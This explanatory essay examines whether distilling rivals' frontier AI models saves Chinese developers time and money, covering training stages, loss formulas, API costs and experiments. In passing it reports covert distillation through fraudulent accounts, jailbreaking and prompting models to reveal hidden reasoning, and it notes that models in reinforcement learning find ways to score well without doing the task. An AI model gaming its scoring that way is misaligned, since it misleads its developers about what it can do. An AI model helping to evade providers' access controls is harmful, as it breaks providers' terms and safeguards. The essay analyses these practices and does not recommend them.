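# Whether distilling a rival's frontier AI model can shortcut years of research, and what that means for US intellectual property

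## What distillation is and what a follower can take from a leading model

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another and usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies have long used it to make small, cheap versions of their own large systems. It is now also a point of dispute between the United States and China. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that distillation campaigns against US models "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap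 with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the US research institute Ai2, accepts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that Anthropic has reason for concern, but he does not consider distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese models can do.

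Both sides agree that distillation happens and helps, but they disagree about how much of the work it replaces. The answer depends on what the work consists of.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier models in this dispute are large language models. These are networks of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that take in text and predict what comes next.

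The work begins with pretraining. Engineers split a vast collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each next token, adjusting its weights to make the right one more likely. This stage needs large clusters of specialised chips, and staff to collect and clean the data. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably follow instructions.

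Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains in the same way, but on example requests paired with good answers, and it needs far less data. Lambert's textbook on this part of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset from 2025 for training models to reason, has about 10 billion tokens. The main expense is getting answers worth imitating. People used to write them, but Lambert now finds that strong models write better answers than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. A rival's model is one source of such answers.

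The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff have to design tasks that a machine can score. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power used in this stage, according to Interconnects, and they have to come from the model being trained, not from somebody else's. Recent training recipes repeat the stage several times. After supervised fine-tuning, Zhipu AI's GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, went through separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, multi-step work with tools and general behaviour, according to an Interconnects survey.

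Most of the cost of developing a model lies outside the final training run. Before that run, a developer tries many data mixtures, network designs and scoring schemes, and many of them fail. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of the research computing budgets at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name). The rest went to experiments, generating training data and basic research, with some chip time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports the same pattern at other laboratories.

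Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Outputs, weights and know-how

A follower can take three different things from a leader, and public argument often runs them together under the word "theft".

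Outputs are the text a model returns in response to requests, usually through an API, which lets paying customers use the model without seeing its weights. They give a follower examples of good behaviour on the questions it thought to ask. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed how much training data a small purchase can yield. According to AsiaOne, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A team can train on saved answers repeatedly without paying the provider again, but it still needs its own base model and the chips to train it. As Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the distiller never downloads the leading model's weights or source code.

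A follower with a model's weights has the finished product and can run it, alter it and train it further without having paid for any of the stages above. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. The leading US companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so a rival would have to steal them. Even then, the rival would not learn from the files how to build the next model.

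Know-how is knowledge of what works, such as which data mixture or scoring scheme to use and which promising ideas fail. It spreads through published papers, staff who change employers, and stolen documents. A follower who has it can skip the failed experiments but must still do the final training run. Given how developers spend their computing budgets, know-how may be the most valuable of the three for a company that already has chips and engineers. In a passage quoted by longform.social, Epoch AI inferred that if most spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results "for a fraction of the original cost".

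A model's outputs can also contain some know-how. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes rivals who ask a strong model to grade other models' answers and explain its whole grading method. The explanation contains criteria that a research team would otherwise have to work out for itself.

### From matched probabilities to generated text

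The term "distillation" dates from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a paper about making a company's own models cheaper to run. Averaging the predictions of many networks works better than using one, but it costs too much to offer to large numbers of users. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a single small model could absorb what such a group had learned. The three Google researchers proposed a more general way to do it.

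Their method relies on the information in a teacher's wrong answers. A network that sorts images gives every category a probability. Shown a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a very small one, but one still many times larger than it gives "carrot". Those ratios show how the teacher groups things, and a bare label ("car") throws them away. To make the small numbers visible, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities q:

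qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and a student would learn almost nothing from the last two. At a temperature of 5, they become roughly 70%, 21% and 9%. The student trains to match these softened probabilities at the same high temperature, then returns to a temperature of 1 when it is used.

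On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network (the student) also had to match the probabilities produced by the large one (the teacher), it made 74 errors, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap. The researchers then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected a single setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. In speech recognition, one distilled model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models. These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The teacher and student belonged to the same team, the tasks were narrow, and the student had the teacher's full list of probabilities for every example.

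The meaning of "distillation" began to widen almost at once. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a 2015 thesis, applied the term to any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. For language models, Lambert traces the shift to 2016 work by Kim and Rush. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a student can learn to match those probabilities one position at a time. But there are too many possible complete answers for the student to match the teacher's probabilities over all of them. Kim and Rush therefore had the teacher write one highly probable answer and trained the student to predict it token by token. This is mathematically the same as supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's text in place of a human's.

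Only that simplification makes it possible to distil a competitor's model. Companies that sell access to a model return text and generally withhold the full probabilities, so Interconnects concludes that an API customer cannot distil a model in the 2015 sense. Lambert would call today's practice training on synthetic data. The term is now used even more loosely than that. Sokhansanj, for example, includes cases where a strong model only judges a weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning.

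Laboratories have meanwhile returned to distillation in the older, technical sense. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it token by token, which corrects the student's own mistakes. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among leading models trained with newer forms of knowledge distillation. These methods compare the two models' probabilities and often require both models to split text into the same tokens. They suit a developer that has the teacher's weights and are of little use to an outsider buying the teacher's text output.

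### Ordinary and covert distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories, acknowledges that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Some laboratories train a large model only to serve as an internal teacher. Others invite outsiders to distil their models. Meta, for example, publishes a guide, Llama's *Distillation*, that explains how to do so with its open-weight Llama models. American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026), Nvidia's latest Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese open-weight models.

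Distilling a competitor's model without its agreement is a grey area. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, but for years they hardly enforced these restrictions. Lambert believes that most start-ups and smaller research groups have done some distilling from closed models. At least one large US company, xAI, has too. Elon Musk, testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI, said that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and answered "Partly" when asked whether xAI had done so with OpenAI's technology.

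When US officials speak of "adversarial distillation" and companies speak of "distillation attacks", they mean something narrower. They mean gathering a model's outputs against the provider's terms, usually through false accounts or resellers. The clearest name for this is covert distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and says the three laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get it anyway.

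People who otherwise disagree nearly agree that the wrong lies in fraud or abuse rather than in distillation itself. The September advisory recognises distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants Washington to sanction industrial-scale fraud and leave the technique alone. Lambert would drop the word "distillation" from the accusation and speak of jailbreaking (tricking a model past its restrictions) or abuse. Whether such conduct breaks US law is a separate question, and depends heavily on how the follower gained access to the model.

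This line separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct but does not measure how much a follower gains, since a student model learns as much from an answer whether or not the buyer used a false name. The likely exception is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Providers often hide or summarise it, so a follower can get the full version only by working around the provider's controls. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that the data would be very hard to train on without these hidden steps. Sokhansanj saw no evidence, as of July 2026, that distillers were obtaining full private reasoning. If Lambert is right and they are, covert access gives them useful training data that they could not get through ordinary access.

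### Two measures of a shortcut

Anthropic wrote that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the federal agencies also claim it saves both time and money. The claims about time and cost need to be tested separately.

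Lead time is the number of months a follower takes to match a capability after the first model reaches it. The time saved by distillation is the lag the follower would have had without a teacher model, minus its lag with one. The money saved is what reaching the same capability independently would have cost, minus what the follower actually spent, including on queries, filtering the answers and the remaining training.

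Distillation can save a follower time without saving it money, or the reverse. Interconnects describes companies with more funding than chips to spend it on. These companies can use another firm's API to rent computing power they cannot buy, and their main gain may be months saved, even at a high price per answer. A small laboratory may mainly save money, because it can pay for answers as it goes instead of committing to a large cluster.

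How much distillation saves also depends on the skill. Lambert expects distilled examples to help most when a developer enters a field where it has few examples of its own, such as the research-level physics problems in the CritPt benchmark, on which US laboratories are far ahead. Answers from a frontier model give the follower a start there, but it would still need to do much filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning to produce a competitive model.

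Neither saving is directly observable, because nobody sees the same company develop the same model without the teacher. Observers can see only the lag that remains. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI judged in its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that frontier capabilities were likely to become widely available in less than a year. A lag that short could reflect a large saving or almost none. Without its teacher, a follower now ten months behind might have been eleven months behind or three years behind.

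## Which stages of building a model can be replaced by another model's outputs

A follower that has collected a leading model's answers still has to train its own model on them. How much it gains depends partly on the training method, and the most efficient methods need information that providers do not sell.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Suppose a teacher and a student both read a prompt and part of an answer. Call this text hₙ, where n is the position of the next token. Each model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability of coming next: pₜ(v | hₙ) for the teacher and pₛ(v | hₙ) for the student. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from its target. If the student can see all of the teacher's probabilities, the loss over an answer of L tokens is:

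Full-probability loss = −(1/L) Σₙ Σᵥ pₜ(v | hₙ) log pₛ(v | hₙ)

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and the outer sum over the tokens in the answer. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. This applies Hinton and colleagues' method one token at a time.

For example, the next word in a worked maths solution could be "divide", "multiply" or "add". The teacher gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. The loss is about 1.18, and it would be 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student gets information about all three words from a single example.

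A student that sees only the teacher's text gets information about one. Its loss is:

Text loss = −(1/L) Σₙ log pₛ(yₙ | hₙ)

Here yₙ is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "divide", the loss at that position is −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and training raises the probability of "divide" and lowers the combined probability of all other tokens. The example does not show that "multiply" was a reasonable second choice.

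A student model can still learn well from its teacher's text alone. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) compared training a student on a teacher's translations with training it to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. From English to German, the one translation the teacher wrote for each sentence carried on average only 1.3% of the probability it spread over all possible translations. Yet the student trained on those translations did better than the one trained to match probabilities. From Thai to English, the two methods worked about equally well.

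Averaged over many samples of the teacher's writing, the loss from training on the text equals the loss from training on the teacher's full probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. A provider that hides its model's probabilities therefore makes each example less informative, but a customer can make up some of the difference by buying more examples. The customer cannot easily make up all of it, because a word that the teacher picks one time in 400 after a given passage would appear on average once in 400 samples continuing from that passage, and long answers rarely share the same preceding text.

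### Why copied answers go wrong in long tasks

Both of these losses usually train the student on text it didn't generate, but in use the student has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a point its training examples didn't cover, which makes another mistake more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), a paper on learning from expert demonstrations, calls this a compounding of errors.

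The problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose a student model has a chance ε of making a mistake at each of H steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the student would lose εH steps on average. If a mistake also spoils every later step, the average loss is about εH²/2 steps while εH is small, so it grows with the square of the task's length. With a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, the student would lose about 5 steps of a 100-step task, but about 370 of a 1,000-step task.

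These figures assume that the student never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can keep error from growing with the square of the length, even if the learner can question the expert during training. Mistakes in written reasoning are usually easier to recover from, because a model can notice a wrong line and start again. Reasoning traces may be valuable partly because they can show a teacher catching its own errors, although the student will make different ones.

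On-policy distillation reduces this problem, because the teacher scores text that the student itself has written. The loss is:

On-policy loss = average, over answers written by the student, of (1/L) Σₙ [log pₛ(yₙ | hₙ) − log pₜ(yₙ | hₙ)]

In the maths example, if the student writes "add", the term for that word is log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.39, a penalty. If it writes "divide", the term is about −0.69, a reward. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of such losses, including mixtures of teacher-written and student-written text. Thinking Machines Lab uses the version given here.

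The company demonstrates the method on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. A small Qwen model treated the question as plain arithmetic. A much larger Qwen model, acting as teacher, gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began the wrong lines of thought. It did not penalize the final wrong answer, which was predictable from the words before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the whole attempt as a failure without locating the mistake.

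The extra detail saves a great deal of computing. According to Qwen team figures cited by Thinking Machines Lab, one student model scored 67.6% on a set of competition maths problems after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation instead.

An outside customer can rarely use this method, because providers sell a model's own answers, not its scores for text it didn't write. OpenAI's API used to reveal the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The company's reasoning models have not offered even that since the first, o1-preview, according to a post on its developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message customers can expect if they request the probabilities.

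A rival's model would also be hard to use as a teacher. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a recipe for merging several specialist models into one, all the teachers start as copies of the student and split text into the same tokens. The paper notes that a teacher's guidance is harder for the student to use when the two models favour different next tokens. *MOPD* (2026), which describes a similar recipe, reports that teachers of the same origin as the student are critical for stable training. A follower with API access to a rival's model can therefore normally use only the text loss.

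### What a rival's answers can replace

A leading model's outputs are most directly useful in supervised fine-tuning, where they can replace nearly all human-written answers. Lambert estimates that such datasets contain around a million prompts. He adds that the prompts are now often harder to get than the answers, especially prompts that come with a carefully built task for later reinforcement learning. A rival's model can suggest prompts too, but somebody has to decide which skills they should cover and check that they are neither trivial nor impossible.

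Training on another model's text can leave traces in the new model's output. Some Chinese models generate text identifying themselves as Claude. Lambert explains this as a side effect of next-token training, in which a student model learns clusters of words that recur in its teacher's answers.

Training on more of a stronger model's answers brings diminishing gains. Thinking Machines Lab trained a small Qwen model on 400,000 problems with answers from the stronger model, and the small model scored 60% on the same competition problems. The lab estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million problems.

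Reasoning traces are more useful for training than bare answers because they contain the steps. A student model trained on the steps can learn to split up a problem, try something and check the result, and these habits carry over to other questions, while one trained only on "the answer is 21" learns to write 21 after that question. When a provider hides the reasoning, a customer can ask the model to explain an answer it just gave. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek used this approach with Claude. An explanation written afterwards may leave out the false starts, so it is less useful than the original trace.

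A leading model can also pick the better of two answers, and a developer can use such comparisons in reinforcement learning. It can grade a student model's attempts against a list of criteria. It can also filter raw text and rewrite what remains, which helps with pretraining data as well. Interconnects describes most distillation as this last kind of work, in which a developer uses a large number of tokens to refine existing data into a small number of good ones. Many different models can do this, so losing access to one provider would cause a follower some inconvenience, but the follower could switch to another.

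### What the follower still has to build

Pretraining is the largest stage that another model's outputs cannot replace. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Lambert's rough upper estimate is that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, together took 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed, less than 3% of DeepSeek's total. Better data can make pretraining more efficient, but a company that distills a rival's model still needs the chips and has to run them for weeks or months.

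Reinforcement learning needs environments, each consisting of a task, the software in which a model attempts it, and a program that scores the result. For a coding task, this might be a copy of a code repository, a bug report and a set of tests. In a June 2026 blog post, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra lists the problems that slow this stage: developers need a wide variety of environments, models find ways to score well without doing the task, scoring programs make errors, and some attempts come from an outdated version of the model when many machines work in parallel. A large set of good answers from Claude would not solve these problems. Claude could write much of the code for an environment, but the follower would then be using it as a programmer and would still have to test the code.

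The follower also has to run models at scale, to generate attempts during training and to serve customers afterwards. Even distillation between a company's own models can be a large engineering project. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models into one with about 250 billion parameters, and calls the training signal "trivial to write down and expensive to serve". In one arrangement, the system had to move the student off the chips at every step, load a teacher, collect its probabilities and reload the student.

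Finally, a developer still has to decide what to try, even with a more capable teacher. According to Lambert, the teams behind two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Ai2's Olmo, have struggled greatly to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. Answers from some teachers make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, according to Interconnects. A follower has to find out which teachers work by experiment, and experiments take up most of a developer's research computing.

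If copying from leaders removed much of this work, followers should run fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research computing budget on final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* looked for this pattern in the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before their stock market listings. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not. Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies. A larger share also wouldn't point to distillation specifically, since any form of learning from the frontier, including reading published papers, could produce it.

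### What a million answers cost

If a follower wants one answer to each of a million prompts, and each answer, including its reasoning, is 10,000 tokens long, the answers total 10 billion tokens. The table uses late-2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Both companies also offer a half-price rate, which at Anthropic is for large batches that do not need an immediate reply.

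| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 10 billion tokens | Cost at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Older Claude Opus models | $25 | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The prompts add little to the cost, only $8,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 if each is 1,000 tokens long. Longer answers and discarded ones add more. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated the size of the campaigns against Claude. A follower that bought four answers of 25,000 tokens for every prompt and kept only the best would need 100 billion tokens, which would cost $4 million at the top price. Prices also fall. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and charges $40 for its successor.

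Even $4 million is only about 0.1% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The basic $400,000 dataset equals about five minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion. These ratios show that answers are cheap, but they don't measure how much of the $4.1 billion a buyer avoids spending. Most of that money went on things that answers cannot replace.

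A fairer comparison is with other ways of getting the same answers. If experts wrote the million answers, spending an hour on each at $50 an hour, the work would cost $50 million and occupy hundreds of people for a year. Using a rival's API instead saves more than 99% of that cost. The saving is far smaller if the follower could have used a good open-weight model as the teacher, since it would then pay only for computing. The value of access to the best model therefore depends on how much better its answers are than those of the best open-weight model.

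People disagree most about the cost of using another model for grading. Lambert argues that nobody can afford to use a model like Claude Fable as a judge during reinforcement learning. If a training run produced 10 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, having Fable 5.2 read them would cost $800,000, and having it write a 500-token verdict on each would cost another $200,000. A large company could pay that once, though perhaps not for every experiment. Lambert's other objections seem stronger. He says such graders are messy and would not improve the student model very much. He also doubts that a company could run a live training job while spreading its access across thousands of accounts.

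Buying enough text for pretraining would cost far more. At $40 per million tokens, 14.8 trillion tokens would cost $592 million, about a hundred times what DeepSeek says it spent on computing to train V3.

DeepSeek's V3 attracted wide attention because it reportedly came close to the best models at a small fraction of their cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that this total excludes earlier research and trial runs of different network designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, data collection and the price of the 2,048-chip cluster that DeepSeek used, since it covers only a notional rent for chips.

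The reported 2.8 million GPU hours is believable for what it counts. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million.

Distillation cannot explain why DeepSeek's $5.6 million training bill was so low. Pretraining took 96% of the GPU hours, and most of the rest went to extending the length of text the model could handle. The final stage, which included supervised fine-tuning, took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at the assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If DeepSeek used answers from other companies' models at that stage, those answers could have improved the model or saved the company some research, which the $5.6 million excludes.

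### Whether distilled data only starts the work

Lambert and Millidge both argue that distilled data mainly provides the early examples (engineers call these a "cold start") that get a model started on reasoning. They attribute most of the later improvement to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by comparing the scores of its attempts, so the model needs at least one attempt at each problem that earns some credit. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 64 tries and p = 1%, it succeeds at least once on about 47% of problems. With p = 0.01%, that falls below 1%. Training on a few good examples from a teacher model can raise p enough for reinforcement learning to work. After that, the model has to learn from its own attempts.

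Millidge adds that the cold start is helpful but not required. A developer can sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones, train on those and repeat. DeepSeek and Microsoft have trained reasoning models without a teacher's traces, although Millidge doubts that Microsoft could remove all such traces from its data, because the internet is now full of them. Millidge also thinks that cutting off access would not leave Chinese companies without data. Western companies pay experts, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. On this view, Chinese companies copy from models because people are slower and more expensive.

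Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. When developers did little reinforcement learning, much more of a model's improvement after pretraining came from supervised fine-tuning, and the quality of the example answers mattered more. Now a distilled dataset is an early step in a much longer process, which often includes on-policy distillation from several specialist models trained in-house.

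Millidge and Lambert have relevant experience because they work at organisations that train models, but those organisations also train on other models' outputs, which gives them a reason to defend the practice. Their argument is also weaker when the student's success rate is very low. Millidge calls training without a cold start "a bit inefficient in compute". That seems right for skills the student already has to some degree. But in the example above, a model with p = 0.01% would need about a hundred times as many tries as one with p = 1% to learn from the same share of problems. In a new and difficult field, a teacher's examples could decide whether a follower can start at all. Lambert concedes something similar on Interconnects, where he writes that a laboratory without a full training pipeline for some skill can get "massive performance boosts" from a little distilled data.

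Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take the opposing view that a company that collects enough of a frontier model's outputs can copy its capabilities without doing as much of the research, computing and data work behind it. They put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on research computing since 2024 at $18 billion. They also argue that the benefit compounds. Leading models now write code, generate training data and run evaluations, so a follower with a better model can develop its next one faster.

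Two leading developers spent the $18 billion, but a follower would never have had to spend that much, since some of it paid for failed experiments that published research now lets others skip. The recipe analogy also makes outputs sound more revealing than they are. A student model can learn to reproduce many of a rival model's capabilities without the follower's researchers learning why the rival's methods work. Wildeford and Bearman concede that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed".

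A follower needs the rival's text only once. After it has trained a specialist on that text and improved it with reinforcement learning, it has the specialist's weights and can use the model's full probabilities to teach every later model it builds. *MOPD* describes such a process, in which a student from one round becomes the basis for the next round's teachers. Even if the rival's original answers account for only a small share of what the latest model can do, they may have let the follower build that model and the ones before it sooner.

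How much time distillation saves depends on what the follower would otherwise have been waiting for, so it can't be inferred from the share of performance that comes from distilled data, which Lambert and Millidge mostly discuss. Suppose a company needs six months to build its environments and three months to collect expert answers. If it can do both at once, a rival's API saves money but no time. If it must use the answers to train a model that makes some progress on the tasks before it can design the environments, the API saves three months. Millidge believes that environments and infrastructure are usually the bottleneck. If so, distillation mainly saves money in established fields such as mathematics and coding, and saves time mainly when a follower enters a field where its own model almost always fails.

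### When a student can pass its teacher

People sometimes argue that a company relying on distillation must always stay behind. The mathematics partly supports this for pure imitation. All three losses are lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so none of them rewards the student for doing better.

Developers rarely rely on imitation alone. Even before reinforcement learning, they can filter the teacher's outputs. If a teacher solves a kind of problem 60% of the time, a developer can check its answers and train the student only on the correct ones, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher gives on average. A student can also learn from several teachers, each the best in its own field.

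Reinforcement learning removes the limit more thoroughly. Agarwal and colleagues combine it with on-policy distillation in a single objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

Objective = average, over answers y written by the student, of (1 − α) r(y) − α D(y)

Here r(y) is the score of an answer, D(y) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets the balance. With α = 1, the student can only imitate. With any lower value, it gains from higher-scoring answers, even ones the teacher would never have written. With α = 0, the student is no longer pulled towards the teacher's probabilities, and its limits are its own capacity, the available computing power and the quality of the scoring. If a program can check the result, as with maths or code, the student can keep improving beyond the teacher's skill. If the teacher is the only judge, the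 student can improve only as far as the teacher can recognise a better answer, which may still be beyond what the teacher can write.

Inside companies, student models have sometimes matched or surpassed their teachers. *MOPD* reports that one student, MiMo-V2-Flash, matched or exceeded its specialist teachers on most tests, although another closed only 91–95% of the gap. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, probably around Claude 3.5, and attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. Because these developers owned the teachers, they could use the teachers' full output probabilities or train on unreleased versions, advantages that a rival would lack.

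An outside follower can meet the essential conditions: a student model that sometimes succeeds, a reliable way to score its attempts, and enough chips to generate them. But it starts from a model the leader has already released, while the leader is usually already training the next one. To take the lead, the follower has to pass its teacher and then gain on that successor, and at that stage it has no teacher's answers to copy.

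## Experiments that measure what a student gains from a stronger teacher

Training the same frontier model twice, once with a rival's answers and once without, would cost too much for an experiment, so researchers use small models instead. Their results have changed considerably since 2023, mainly because teacher models began to write out their reasoning. The results also depend heavily on what the researchers chose as the alternative to a teacher.

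### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, many people in the industry expected open models to catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. The developers of Vicuna, one such model, estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the method worked as well as it seemed to.

The Berkeley team trained open base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters (weights) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

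The students did much worse on tests with checkable answers. In general knowledge, factual questions and programming, they scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. Training on more ChatGPT text did not help. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, one student reproduced ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was entirely wrong. The crowd workers, who were not specialists, could easily miss such errors.

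Larger base models did score steadily better. Narrow imitation also worked. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, the students came close to ChatGPT on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models rather than rely on imitation.

That advice has held up, but the experiment is weaker evidence about today's distillation. The students were small and trained on whatever users happened to ask. The dataset was tiny by current standards. Lambert's upper estimate of what two Chinese companies took from Claude is 400 billion tokens, more than 2,500 times as many. Most of the conversations contained finished answers with little of the reasoning behind them.

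### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so anyone could then train a student model on full reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, directly compares learning with and without a teacher.

The student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It trained another by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on maths, code and science problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right on a single try. AIME is a competition exam for strong US high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier maths problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench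 tests programming.

| Test | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | Trained on R1's answers | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On the AIME, the student with a teacher scored about 7 points below R1, which has 671 billion parameters, while the student without one scored 33 points below R1.

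Much smaller datasets also work. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once. They kept the wrong answers, about 15% of the total, and trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on the full set. The distilled model scored 61.2% on the 2024 exam, up from 16.8%. Other teams had built three public models from the same base by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, and the best of these scored 50.6%. On a harder contest, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, the distilled model scored 34.6% and the best of the three scored 20.9%.

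If R1's answers were about 14,000 tokens long, as the student's were on the 2024 exam, the dataset contained about 13 million tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI charge $40 per million tokens for their top models, so that much text would cost a little over $500.

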